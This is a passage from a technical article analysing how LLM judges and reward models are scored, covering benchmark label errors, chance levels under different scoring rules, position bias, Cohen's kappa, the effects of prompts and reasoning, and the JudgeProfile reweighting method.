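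Flagged labels affect how to interpret RM-Bench's Hard scores in chat. Even if every flagged label there were wrong, a perfect judge would score about 68%. The 2024 leader, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 33.9%, so it still had a strong style bias. But in some of the errors that look like style bias, the shorter response leaves out what the user asked for.

Human preference labels are harder to audit because there is often no fact to check them against. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test pairs in HH-RLHF, a large collection of human preferences. A statistical method flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs as suspicious, and three language models reviewed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 191 of the labels wrong. At least two of the models marked the same label wrong in 118 pairs, and all three did so in only 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about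 calling a label wrong.

Wrong labels can also help identify suspect high scores, since a good judge should usually disagree with them. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led on RewardBench 2 in 2025, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. Land and Bikel suspect contamination or tuning to benchmarks of this kind, but couldn't tell which because the training data aren't public. If the same difference held on RewardBench 2, where they flagged about one item in ten, it would add roughly four points to the model's score.

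## Scoring rules and chance levels

An LLM judge that always picks the first response, without reading either one, would score 100% on RewardBench as usually loaded, with every chosen response first. If the order were shuffled, it would score about 50%. On JudgeBench, which shows each pair in both orders, it would score 0%. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule and the chance level, which is the score a judge would get by guessing under that rule.

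### One verdict or two

Single-order accuracy counts one verdict per pair. For both-orders accuracy, the judge compares the responses twice, with their positions swapped the second time, and the pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the chosen response both times. A judge that answers "A" twice has picked a different response each time, so the pair counts as an error.

Some judges may also call a tie. JudgeBench counts one correct verdict and one tie as correct, but counts two ties or two contradictory verdicts as an error. Tan and colleagues argue that in the last two cases the judge is guessing or can't reliably tell the responses apart.

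Under this rule, a judge benefits from being allowed to call a tie. If it is right in one order and unsure in the other, having to choose may lead it to contradict itself and get the pair wrong, whereas calling a tie in the second order would still get the pair right. Tan's team tried two sets of instructions with GPT-4o. The plainer set, which gave 50.9%, doesn't allow ties, and the other, which gave 56.6%, does. Some of that 5.7-point gain may come from the tie option rather than better judgment.

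### What guessing scores

A judge that flips a fair coin for each verdict is right half the time in each order, so it is right in both orders on 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of pairs. If it chooses at random among A, B and a tie, its two verdicts can combine in nine equally likely ways. JudgeBench counts three of them as correct (right twice, right then tie, tie then right), which gives 3/9, or 33%.

Swapping the two responses doesn't change a reward model's scores. A reward model that scored at random would therefore be right in both orders on half of the pairs and wrong in both on the other half, so its chance level is 50% under either rule.

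| How the judge guesses | Single-order accuracy (%) | Both-orders accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip for each verdict | 50 | 25 |
| Random choice among A, B and tie | 33 | 33 |
| Always the first response | 50 | 0 |
| Always a tie | 0 | 0 |
| Reward model with random scores | 50 | 50 |

The single-order column assumes that the chosen response comes first in half of the pairs and that a tie counts as an error.

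Many judges lean towards one position without always choosing it. If a guessing judge picks the first response with probability $q$, its chance of being right in both orders is $q(1-q)$, which is 25% at $q = 0.5$ and 9% at $q = 0.9$.

### Whether the judges near 50% on JudgeBench were guessing

According to the JudgeBench paper, many strong models do only slightly better than random guessing, and GPT-4o does no better than guessing with the plainer instructions. Tan and colleagues also report that almost all the judges they tested that were trained specially for the task scored below "the random guessing baseline of 50%". That baseline is right for the reward models, which scored between 59% and 64%. It is right for an LLM judge only if its guesses never change with the order of the responses.

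A judge that is guessing should pick the wrong response in both orders about as often as it picks the right one in both orders, however strong its position bias. GPT-4o's 50.9% means that it was right in both orders on 178 of the 350 pairs. On the other 172, it was either wrong in both orders or chose a different response in each, so it could have been guessing only if its choice almost never changed with the order. If its choice changed on a quarter of the pairs, it was wrong in both orders on only about 84, less than half as often as it was right in both.

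Tan's team didn't publish how often GPT-4o contradicted itself. But in their 2026 comparison, Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, which had almost the same single-order accuracy on JudgeBench as GPT-4o, changed its verdict on 25% of the pairs when they swapped the responses. GPT-4o was therefore almost certainly doing much better than guessing. Its 56.6% with the other instructions was also almost certainly much better than guessing, because those instructions offer five verdicts (a strong or a slight preference for either response, or a tie), and guessing evenly among them would give 32%.

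The published figures for two of the specially trained judges are enough to work out every outcome. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter judge by Skywork, never called a tie and always gave a usable verdict. It was right both times on 187 of 350 pairs (53.4%), wrong both times on 97, and contradicted itself on 66. Pairs it got right both times were about twice as common as pairs it got wrong both times, although a score of 53.4% looks like a coin flip.

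Averaged over the two orders, this judge was right 62.9% of the time, and Skywork's reward model built on the same language model scored 62.3%. Under JudgeBench's rule the reward model leads by nine points, and Tan and colleagues conclude from results like this that reward models generally outperform LLM judges. In this case the scoring rule accounts for the whole lead. The lead still matters to a developer who needs verdicts that don't depend on the order, but a system that asks only once per pair would get about the same accuracy from either model.

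At the other extreme, guessing can produce a very low score. With the plainer instructions, the small model Mistral 7B answered "A" in 624 of its 700 verdicts and scored 7.4%. By the formula above, a judge that guessed with that preference for A would score about 10%. Mistral's score, though far below 50%, is therefore not evidence that it did worse than guessing.

### From one order to both orders

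If there are no ties, three outcomes are possible for each pair. Let $b$ be the share of pairs on which a judge is right in both orders, $f$ the share on which it is right in only one, and $w$ the share on which it is wrong in both. Its single-order accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is

$$p = b + \frac{f}{2}$$

because it gets half credit for each pair on which its verdict changes. Both-orders accuracy is $b$, so it can't be higher than $p$. Since the three shares add up to 1, it also follows that

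$$2p - 1 = b - w$$

and because $w$ can't be negative, $b$ is at least $2p-1$. Both-orders accuracy therefore lies between $2p-1$ and $p$. A judge with a single-order accuracy of 80% could score anywhere from 60% to 80%. It reaches 80% if its verdicts never depend on the order, and falls to 60% if every one of its errors does.

Norman and colleagues report a single-order accuracy of 66.7% for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, so its both-orders accuracy should lie between 33% and 67%. Tan and colleagues report 56.6%, which is within this range. If everything else were equal, the ten-point difference would mean that GPT-4o changes its verdict on about 20% of the pairs when the responses are swapped, which is plausible for a judge of its strength.

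But the instructions differed too, so the scoring rule may account for only part of the drop. Norman's team also requested the model as "gpt-4o", without a date, so OpenAI may have supplied a later version than the one tested in 2024. The two results are compatible, but they can't show how much each difference contributed.

GPT-4o-mini allows a better check, because Norman and colleagues published both its single-order accuracy (67.6%) and the share of pairs on which it changed its verdict (38%). Subtracting half of 38 from 67.6 gives an estimated both-orders accuracy of 48.6%, and Tan's team measured 50.0%.

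### How often verdicts change with the order

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which a judge's verdict changes when the two responses swap places. Norman and colleagues measured it for 17 judges, and the average was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. The last column of the table gives an estimate of both-orders accuracy, calculated as the single-order score minus half the flip rate.

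| Judge | Flip rate on MT-Bench (%) | Flip rate on JudgeBench (%) | JudgeBench, single order (%) | JudgeBench, both orders, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9 | 36.7 | 64.5 | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 25.3 | 66.4 | 54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7 | 38.0 | 67.6 | 49 |
| GLM-5 | 9.6 | 22.7 | 80.4 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 81.2 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 95.6 | 95 |
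| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 95 |

Thirteen of the 17 judges flipped more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and ten of them at least one and a half times as often. This is probably because position influences a judge more when it can't tell which response is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve almost all the JudgeBench pairs, so position had little influence there. They flipped slightly more often on MT-Bench, where many pairs may have no clear winner. A judge's flip rate therefore depends heavily on the pairs, and a low rate on easy pairs doesn't imply a low rate on hard ones.

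The scoring rule can also change a ranking. GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 are less than a point apart in one order but about seven points apart in the estimates for both orders. GPT-4o-mini scores slightly higher than Llama 3.3 70B in one order but about five points lower in the estimates for both. The estimates are rough because the single-order scores come from one arrangement of the pairs rather than an average over two.

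Some developers test a judge's reliability by running it several times on the same pairs and checking that the verdicts agree. This can't detect position bias if the order stays the same, because a judge that prefers the first response will tend to prefer it again. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat agreement of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but swapping the order of the responses changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs there and 37% in JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues call this the "consistency-bias paradox".

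A judge can flip on many pairs without favouring one position overall, because it may pick whichever response is shown first in some pairs and whichever is shown second in others. Norman and colleagues therefore also report position bias, which they define as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to position A, with every pair shown in both orders. MiniMax M2.7 flipped on 18% of the MT-Bench pairs but had a position bias of only 0.02, so its flips went in both directions about equally often.

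However, the published bias values don't all fit the flip rates. Without ties, a judge that flips on a share $f$ of the pairs can have a position bias of at most $f/2$, which it reaches if every flip favours the same position. For Qwen 3 8B the limit would be 0.095, but the reported bias is 0.192. The calculation may have counted ties or used the difference between the shares for A and B, which is twice as large. The flip rates are easier to interpret, and they match the JudgeBench results for GPT-4o-mini from two separate teams.

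LLM judges also need a shuffled RewardBench because of position bias. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 80% of the pairs, wrong in both on 5%, and picks whichever response comes first on the remaining 15%. It would score 95% if the chosen response always came first and 80% if it always came second. Shuffling gives about 87.5%, the average of the two. The results on those 15% of pairs then depend on chance, but across nearly 3,000 pairs this moves the score by less than a point. RewardBench's own program for LLM judges shuffles the pairs, but someone who writes a new test program for the dataset could easily miss this step and measure a judge's preference for the first position along with its accuracy.

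### One correct response among four

RewardBench 2 avoids some of these problems by using sets of four responses in most domains, which lowers the chance level to 25%. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because it leaves strong models more room to improve and keeps weak ones further from chance.

Four responses are also harder to judge than two, even if the wrong ones are no more convincing. A reward model succeeds only if the correct response gets a higher score than all three wrong ones. Suppose it wins each of these comparisons 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it wins all three with probability

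$$0.9^3 = 0.729$$

so a score of 90% on pairs becomes 73% on sets of four.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because all three comparisons involve the same correct response. If a reward model scores that response too low, the response will probably lose to several wrong ones at once. The errors then fall in fewer sets, so the score is higher than it would be if they were independent. For example, a random guess among four responses is right 25% of the time, while three independent coin flips would all succeed only 12.5% of the time.

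A model that wins 90% of its comparisons must score between 70% and 90% on sets of four. It would score 70% if no two errors fell in the same set, and 90% if errors always came three to a set. If the scores of right and wrong responses follow bell curves of equal width, it would score about 78%.

This arithmetic could account for much of the drop between the two versions of RewardBench, which Malik and colleagues put at about 20 points on average, so the new material may not be much harder. If a reward model scores 87% on pairs, moving from two responses to four on equally difficult material would lower its score to about 73% under the bell-curve assumption, or 66% with independent errors. These figures are rough because the published scores are averages over different domains and the Ties domain has its own scoring rule.

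A common way to compare scores with different chance levels is to subtract the chance level and rescale the result:

$$\text{Adjusted score} = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ the chance level. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. An accuracy of 90% on pairs becomes 0.80, and 78% on sets of four becomes 0.71. In the bell-curve example, these two scores belong to the same model with the same ability, so the adjustment removes only part of the difference. It would remove all of it only if a judge either knew the answer to an item or guessed blindly among all the options. In that case, 90% on pairs would correspond to 85% on sets of four.

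The adjustment also requires a single chance level, but no single level for both-orders accuracy fits every judge. GPT-4o's 50.9% on JudgeBench becomes 0.34 if the chance level is 25% and 0.02 if it is 50%. Averaging accuracy over the two orders avoids this problem, because the chance level is then 50% for every judge that can't call a tie. If $p$ is the averaged accuracy, the adjusted score is $2p-1$, which equals the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders minus the share it gets wrong in both. Of the two Skywork models above, the LLM judge scores 0.26 and the reward model 0.25.

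### Cohen's kappa and the gap on MT-Bench

Cohen's kappa makes the same adjustment but estimates the chance level from the data:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the label. The expected agreement $p_e$ is the share that would match if the judge gave each verdict as often as it does now, but independently of the labels. If labels and verdicts are both half A and half B, the expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. GPT-4o's RewardBench accuracy of 88.3% then corresponds to a kappa of 0.77. If every label were A, as in RewardBench without shuffling, the observed and expected agreement would be equal, and kappa would be zero for any judge that made at least one mistake.

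Norman and colleagues argue that accuracy greatly overstates how well judges can tell responses apart. On MT-Bench, exact match, their accuracy measure, is 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for all 21 judges. They explain that MT-Bench's three labels (A, B and tie) are balanced, so chance agreement is about one third and an exact match of 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

Their own formula gives a different result. With an exact match of 0.85 and a chance agreement of 1/3, kappa is

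$$\frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.78$$

which is only 7 points below the exact match. For kappa to be 0.48 at that chance level, the observed agreement would have to be about 65%, so the agreement that went into kappa must be much lower than the published exact match.

The probable reason is that the two figures cover different items. Exact match excludes the comparisons that the human labellers called a tie. Norman and colleagues don't state that kappa includes them, but they describe it as a measure over three labels, which makes sense only if ties are included. When the label is a tie and the judge picks a winner, the item counts as a disagreement in kappa but is left out of exact match.

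The size of the gap fits this explanation. Suppose 20% of the labels are ties, and the judge never predicts a tie but matches 85% of the other labels. Its overall agreement is 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%. The expected agreement is 40%, because the judge can match only the A and B labels and would match half of those by chance. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47, close to the reported values. Working backwards from each judge's two published figures gives a share of ties between about 15% and 22% for all 21 judges. All the judges were scored against the same labels, so the shares should be similar. The small differences could be because some judges correctly identify a few ties.

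If both figures excluded ties, an exact match of 85% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.70. The correction for chance therefore accounts for only about 15 points of the gap. The other 20 or so come from including tied items, which a judge that rarely calls a tie will almost always get wrong.

Norman and colleagues' explanation of why the gap between accuracy and kappa differs between benchmarks has a similar problem. They write that balanced labels raise the agreement expected by chance and so widen the gap. But chance agreement is lower with three balanced labels (1/3) than with two (1/2). With two balanced labels, kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the gap equals the share of wrong verdicts. GPT-4o gets 11.7% of the RewardBench pairs wrong, and its reported gap there is 13.8 points. It gets 33.3% of the JudgeBench pairs wrong, and the gap is 35.8 points. The gap is smaller on RewardBench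 because judges make fewer mistakes there, and it adds almost no information beyond the accuracy.

The remaining two points or so probably come from verdicts that named neither response, which kappa seems to include and exact match seems to exclude. This would also explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench by exact match (96.4% to 95.6%) but trails it by kappa (0.84 to 0.88). The figures are consistent with about 5% of Gemini's verdicts and 2% of Claude's naming neither response. Counting those verdicts as errors would put Gemini at about 92% and Claude at about 94%, so the order of the top two judges depends on whether they are counted.

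A kappa that includes ties is useful because it measures whether a judge can recognise that people see no clear winner. Norman and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.48 as moderate, which is fair as a general description, but people don't agree much better with each other on these comparisons. Human raters in the original MT-Bench paper agreed 63% of the time with ties included, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42 if a fifth of their labels were ties and the rest were evenly split. The 21 judges' kappas range from 0.38 to 0.51.

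## How the judge's prompt, reasoning and criteria change its score

Tan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the same 350 JudgeBench pairs in three ways, using the same scoring rule each time. It scored 50.9% when it had to name the better response and write nothing else, and 56.6% when it first wrote its own answer to the question. It scored 34.0% in ChatEval, a method in which two copies of the model discuss the responses for up to four turns and then grade each response from 1 to 10. A benchmark score therefore depends on the judge's set-up as well as the model.

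ChatEval's low score on JudgeBench may come mostly from ties rather than from the discussion between its agents. Two polished answers can easily get the same grade, and JudgeBench counts it as an error when a judge ties them in both presentation orders.

### Prompts and reasoning effort on JudgeBench

The prompt behind the 50.9% allows only the name of the better output as a reply. The longer prompt behind the 56.6%, from the chatbot leaderboard Arena-Hard, has the judge write its own answer, compare both responses with it, correct their mistakes and explain its verdict. It also allows ties, which can raise a score under JudgeBench's rule. GPT-4o got 20 more pairs right with the longer prompt, but Tan's team didn't test these changes separately, so the judge's own answer may account for only part of the gain.

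Mistral 7B, a small model, scored about 7% with both the shorter and the longer prompt. With the shorter prompt it almost always picked the first response, and with the longer one it called a tie in 618 of its 700 verdicts.

A judge can also do fairly well without writing out its reasoning. Skywork's 70-billion-parameter judge, which was trained specially for judging, gives only a verdict and scored 57.4%. Llama 3.1 70B, the model it is built on, scored 52.3% with the longer prompt.

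The results for o3-mini are easier to interpret because only the reasoning effort changed. This setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Knowledge (%) | Reasoning (%) | Maths (%) | Coding (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| Medium | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| High | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

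o3-mini judged 36 more pairs correctly at high reasoning effort than at low. Of these, 20 were logic puzzles in the reasoning category, and only seven came from the 154 knowledge pairs. Some of the gain may come from more consistent verdicts, since each verdict had to hold when the two responses were shown in either order.

These results are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer judges score far higher. But the effect is large enough to matter when comparing published scores. Norman and colleagues, for example, limited their judges' reasoning, so some of those judges could probably score higher on JudgeBench than reported.

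### Why solving first helps with some pairs

On a pair with a correctness label, a judge that has solved the question can pick the response that agrees with its own answer. Solving first can also mislead it. Suppose a judge always follows its own answer when one of the responses matches it, and guesses otherwise. If it solves a share $s$ of the questions, and on a share $m$ its own answer is the same wrong answer as the rejected response's, its single-order accuracy is

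$$s + \frac{1-s-m}{2}$$

A judge that solves 55% of the questions would score about 78% if its mistakes never matched the rejected response, and 55% if they always did. GPT-4o wrote the rejected responses in JudgeBench, so its mistakes as a judge probably match them often. This may be one reason the longer prompt raised its score so little.

Solving first should help less on pairs with a preference label, because there may be no correct answer to compare the responses with. If the prompt asks for a wedding toast, writing one might help the judge notice what a good toast needs, but it could also make the judge favour whichever response resembles its own, even if people voted for the other. This is only an expectation, because Tan's team didn't compare the two prompts on human votes.

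### Reasoning and other aids in small judges

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning with other ways of improving an LLM judge. It tested three small Qwen 3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters), which can run with or without reasoning. Each model judged every RewardBench pair in both orders. Some published scores equal a whole number of correct pairs plus half a pair, so accuracy must be an average over the two orders, and guessing would score 50%.

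The judges without reasoning also ran with one of four aids:

- three, five or seven example pairs with the right verdicts
- a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- a rubric, which is a short list of criteria, written separately for each of RewardBench's subsets
- a combination of several verdicts on the same pair, at three times the compute

The table shows the results for the 4B model. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations relative to the plain judge's, averaged over the four sections.

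| Set-up | Chat (%) | Chat Hard (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Average (%) | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Combined verdicts | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
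| Reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Reasoning raised the average by more than ten points while using less than twice the compute. Seven examples raised it by less than half as much and used over four times as much compute as reasoning, because the judge has to reread them for every pair. These figures don't measure waiting time, though. A model can read a long prompt quickly but has to write its reasoning one token at a time. The figure for the reference answer also presumably leaves out the compute Claude used to write that answer.

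Jayarao and colleagues write that reasoning helps most in Chat Hard, but in their results all three models gained more in the Reasoning section, although the 4B model's two gains were almost equal. Even with reasoning, the smallest model stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety, so reasoning alone can't turn a very weak model into a usable judge.

Reasoning and rubrics helped most in different sections. Reasoning raised the 4B model's score by 19 points in the Reasoning section, where most of the wrong responses contain a bug, but by less than four in Safety. The rubrics raised it by 11 points in Safety and by less than two in Reasoning. A list of criteria can specify when a refusal is the right response, but the judge still has to find bugs itself. The 1.7B model showed the same contrast in Safety, gaining 13 points from the rubrics and almost nothing from reasoning.

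However, the Safety rubrics may have made the task too easy. Safety has five subsets, and in each one the right response is either always the cautious one or always the helpful one. A rubric written for a single subset can therefore nearly reveal the answer. A developer whose users send a mix of both kinds of request would have to use one rubric for all of them, and would probably gain less.

Jayarao's team also tested whether reasoning makes the 4B model's verdicts more stable, on a sample of 1,000 pairs. They swapped the responses or added a misleading sentence, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one response, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. In another test, they had a language model lengthen the rejected response.

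| Change | Same verdict, no reasoning (%) | Same verdict, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses swapped | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claim that most people prefer one response | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Claim about which system or expert wrote a response | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Mention of the author's demographic group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant sentence about the author | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Rejected response made longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

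Reasoning reduced position bias most where it also raised accuracy. With reasoning, the share of verdicts that didn't change when the responses swapped places rose from 76% to 96% in the Reasoning section but stayed at 95% in Chat. This suggests that reasoning reduces position bias mainly by giving the judge a better basis for its verdict. Reasoning doesn't remove the effect of length, since the reasoning judge still changed its verdict on 28% of the Chat Hard pairs when the rejected response grew longer.

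In a multilingual version of RewardBench, reasoning raised the average score by almost nine points. All these results come from models with at most four billion parameters. Larger judges may gain less on RewardBench, where they already do well.

### What JudgeProfile fits to each benchmark

A rubric states the criteria in words for the judge to apply. *JudgeProfile*, published in September 2026, describes a way to set them with numbers instead. The researchers asked 21 language models to compare the responses in 50,013 pairs on 87 attributes, such as verbosity, formatting, empathy and factual accuracy. In each question, they asked which response had more of a single attribute.

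The judge answered every question twice, with the responses in both orders. The result $d_k$ for attribute $k$ is 1 if it named response A both times, −1 if it named B both times, and 0 otherwise. A formula then combines the 87 results into a verdict:

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \sigma(b + w_1d_1 + w_2d_2 + \dots + w_{87}d_{87})$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, and $b$ is a constant. The weights $w_k$ are the profile. A large positive weight means that more of the attribute counts strongly in a response's favour, and a negative weight means that more of the attribute counts against the response.

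The researchers fitted the weights in two ways. In the first, they chose the weights that best predicted the judge's overall verdicts. These weights show which criteria seem to affect the judge's verdicts most, and they predict about 82% of those verdicts. The weights can differ a lot even between related models. Gemma 4 31B gives more weight to following instructions than to a correct final answer, while Gemma 3 27B gives more weight to empathy.

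In the second, which it calls reweighting, *JudgeProfile* chose the weights that best predicted a dataset's labels. It fitted them separately for each judge and each of 17 datasets, using 75% of the pairs, and tested them on the other 25%. The language model stayed the same and was not given the weights or a description of the criteria. After reweighting, the formula calculates the verdict from the model's answers about the attributes.

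The table shows average scores over the 21 judges for some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Test pairs | Judge's own verdict (%) | After reweighting (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, one hard pairing | 286 | 65.1 | 94.4 | +29.4 |
| MT-Bench | 783 | 62.1 | 78.5 | +16.5 |
| PPE, correctness labels | 627 | 66.6 | 74.5 | +7.8 |
| PPE, human votes | 1,000 | 63.8 | 65.8 | +2.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 414 | 84.6 | 86.5 | +1.9 |
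| RewardBench | 1,120 | 87.5 | 87.3 | −0.2 |
| JudgeBench | 154 | 73.2 | 70.9 | −2.4 |

Several of these sets differ from the standard benchmarks. The RewardBench set has 4,481 pairs in all, compared with 2,985 in the core set. For JudgeBench, the researchers used 617 pairs but don't say which. The standard set has 350 pairs and the set written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 270, so they probably used both and left out three pairs. Kimi K3's score of 93.5% on the test portion therefore can't be compared directly with scores on the standard set, which is somewhat easier.

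The two columns of scores also come from different procedures. For its own verdict, the judge is asked once, with the responses in one order, and a tie or an unusable reply counts as an error. The reweighted verdict combines 174 answers per pair and always produces a winner. A judge that often calls a tie can therefore score higher after reweighting even if the criteria don't improve its judgments.

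This probably explains much of the gain on MT-Bench. Qwen3.5-122B's score there rose from 50.6% to 79.9%, but all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues compared scored at least 78.8% without any fitting. Norman and colleagues excluded pairs that people had called a tie, as *JudgeProfile* does, and apparently also excluded verdicts that named neither response.

### The gain on RM-Bench and the answer key

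The RM-Bench pairs all come from one of the nine style combinations, in which the right answer is the concise version and the wrong one is the detailed version with Markdown. A judge that always chose the plainer response would score 100%. The longer response is right in 3.8% of these pairs, so a judge that always chose the shorter one would score about 96%, slightly more than the reweighted judges' average.

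For example, suppose a judge gives factual accuracy a weight of 1, detail 0.8 and formatting 0.5. The right answer is more accurate but has less detail and formatting, so its total is 1 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.3. The formula gives it a 43% chance of being better, so the judge picks the wrong answer.

Now suppose reweighting leaves the weight for accuracy at 1 but changes the other two to −1.5 and −1. The total for the right answer is 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.5, which gives it a 97% chance of being chosen. If the judge missed the factual error, the accuracy term would be zero, but the right answer would still have a 92% chance, so the judge could choose correctly without noticing the error.

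On this part of RM-Bench, the objection that the fitted criteria merely reveal the answer key is largely right. Testing on held-out pairs prevents the fit from memorising individual labels, but it doesn't rule this out, because every held-out pair follows the same pattern as the training pairs. *JudgeProfile* warns that the labels are highly predictable from style here and that the other pairings need a separate test.

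The results still help explain the judges' original errors. Mistral Small 24B scored 29.7% before reweighting, far below chance, so its overall verdicts must have favoured the wrong responses for their length and formatting. Reweighting raised its score to 94.1%, so it could evidently identify which response was longer or had more formatting. Some of its errors may have occurred because it lacked the information that RM-Bench ranks correctness above everything else.

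Fitting the weights to all nine pairings would be a fairer test. Style would then favour the wrong answer as often as the right one, so a judge that simply preferred plain text would score about 50%. If the reweighted judges still scored much higher than before, the gain would come from giving correctness more weight. The strongest judges have less to gain from fitting. Kimi K3 and Muse Glimmer 30B, a small open model from Meta, scored 83.6% on the hard pairing without it.

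Learning criteria from the labels can be reasonable. If a company's customers prefer short answers, its judge should learn to prefer them too, and a few hundred labelled pairs may be enough. On three datasets where the researchers varied the number of labels, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256. Learning from labels becomes a problem when the pattern exists only in the benchmark. Choosing the more verbose response agrees with the labels 79% of the time in Nectar, a set of AI preferences, but only 27% of the time in the part of PPE with correctness labels. Weights that suit one of these datasets could therefore make the judge less accurate on the other, and part of the gain on PPE's correctness labels may come from a preference for shorter answers.

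Describing the criteria in words usually helped less than reweighting. For four of the judges, the researchers turned the six attributes with the largest weights for each dataset into a rubric. This raised the judges' accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 points over all 17 datasets. Reweighting with the same six attributes raised accuracy more for three of the judges and by about the same amount for the fourth, Qwen3.5-27B.

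### Why reweighting did not help on JudgeBench

The right and wrong answers in JudgeBench are similar in style, so weighting stylistic attributes does little to separate them. The 87 attributes include the correctness of the final answer, but weighting it heavily can't help if the judge doesn't know which answer is correct.

Reweighting lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points, but its effect varied widely between judges. Of the ten judges that scored at least 80% on their own, nine got worse after reweighting. Kimi K3 fell from 93.5% to 80.5% and Qwen3.5-9B from 80.5% to 64.3%. Of the 11 weaker judges, eight improved. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B rose from 50.6% to 66.9%. With 154 test pairs, each score has a margin of error of several points, but the largest changes are too big to be chance.

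The losses show a limit of the method. The formula uses only a judge's answers about the attributes and leaves out the verdict that a strong judge can reach by working through the problem. Many of those answers are zero in JudgeBench because the judge saw no difference or changed its answer when the order of the responses changed. If the formula had also included the judge's own verdict, the strong judges would probably have lost much less. The weak judges may have gained from answering many more questions about each pair, in both orders, and from no longer being able to call a tie, so their gains don't necessarily mean that they had been using the wrong criteria.

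The judges' answers about individual attributes are better evidence that JudgeBench requires ability. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 93% of the time on which response was more verbose and 85% of the time on which had more formatting. They agreed only 64% of the time on factual accuracy and 66% on the correctness of the final answer, where guessing would give about 50%. So two judges can see the same difference in style and value it differently, but they often disagree about which response is correct. Better criteria can settle only the disagreement over how to value style.

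These figures count only cases in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. For the correctness of the final answer, only about one in ten of the cases where the judges chose different winners met this condition. Counting only these consistent cases also inflates *JudgeProfile*'s main finding, that judges that disagree overall still agree on 86% of the attribute comparisons. The figure is about 70% with answers from one order.

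RewardBench scores also hardly changed, but here the reason is probably that a single set of weights has to serve sections that reward different things. A preference for fuller answers, for example, helps in Chat but can hurt in Chat Hard. Yue and colleagues did raise a judge's score by writing separate guidance for each section, which suggests that criteria matter on RewardBench when they can vary with the task.

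## How to read averages and rankings

On RM-Bench, the reward model BTRM_Qwen2_7b and the chatbot SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, used as a reward model, have nearly the same average accuracy but make very different mistakes. Liu and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |

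BTRM scores 33 points higher than SOLAR on Easy, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and 35 points lower on Hard, where the wrong answer has it. The two models score about the same when both answers have the same style.

Which model is the better choice depends on how often each kind of pair comes up in use:

$$\text{Expected accuracy} = f_1a_1 + f_2a_2 + f_3a_3 + \dots$$

Each $f$ is the share of pairs that can trigger a particular failure mode, and each $a$ is the model's accuracy on those pairs. RM-Bench's average gives Easy, Normal and Hard pairs a share of one third each, but the shares in real collections of pairs can be very different. In *JudgeProfile*'s data, the more verbose response was better in 79% of the Nectar pairs but in only 27% of PPE's correctness pairs. The table uses these figures as the share of Easy pairs and counts all other pairs as Hard.

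| Mix of pairs | SOLAR (%) | BTRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds, as in RM-Bench | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Longer response better in 79% of pairs | 60.0 | 78.9 |
| Longer response better in 27% of pairs | 66.2 | 49.7 |

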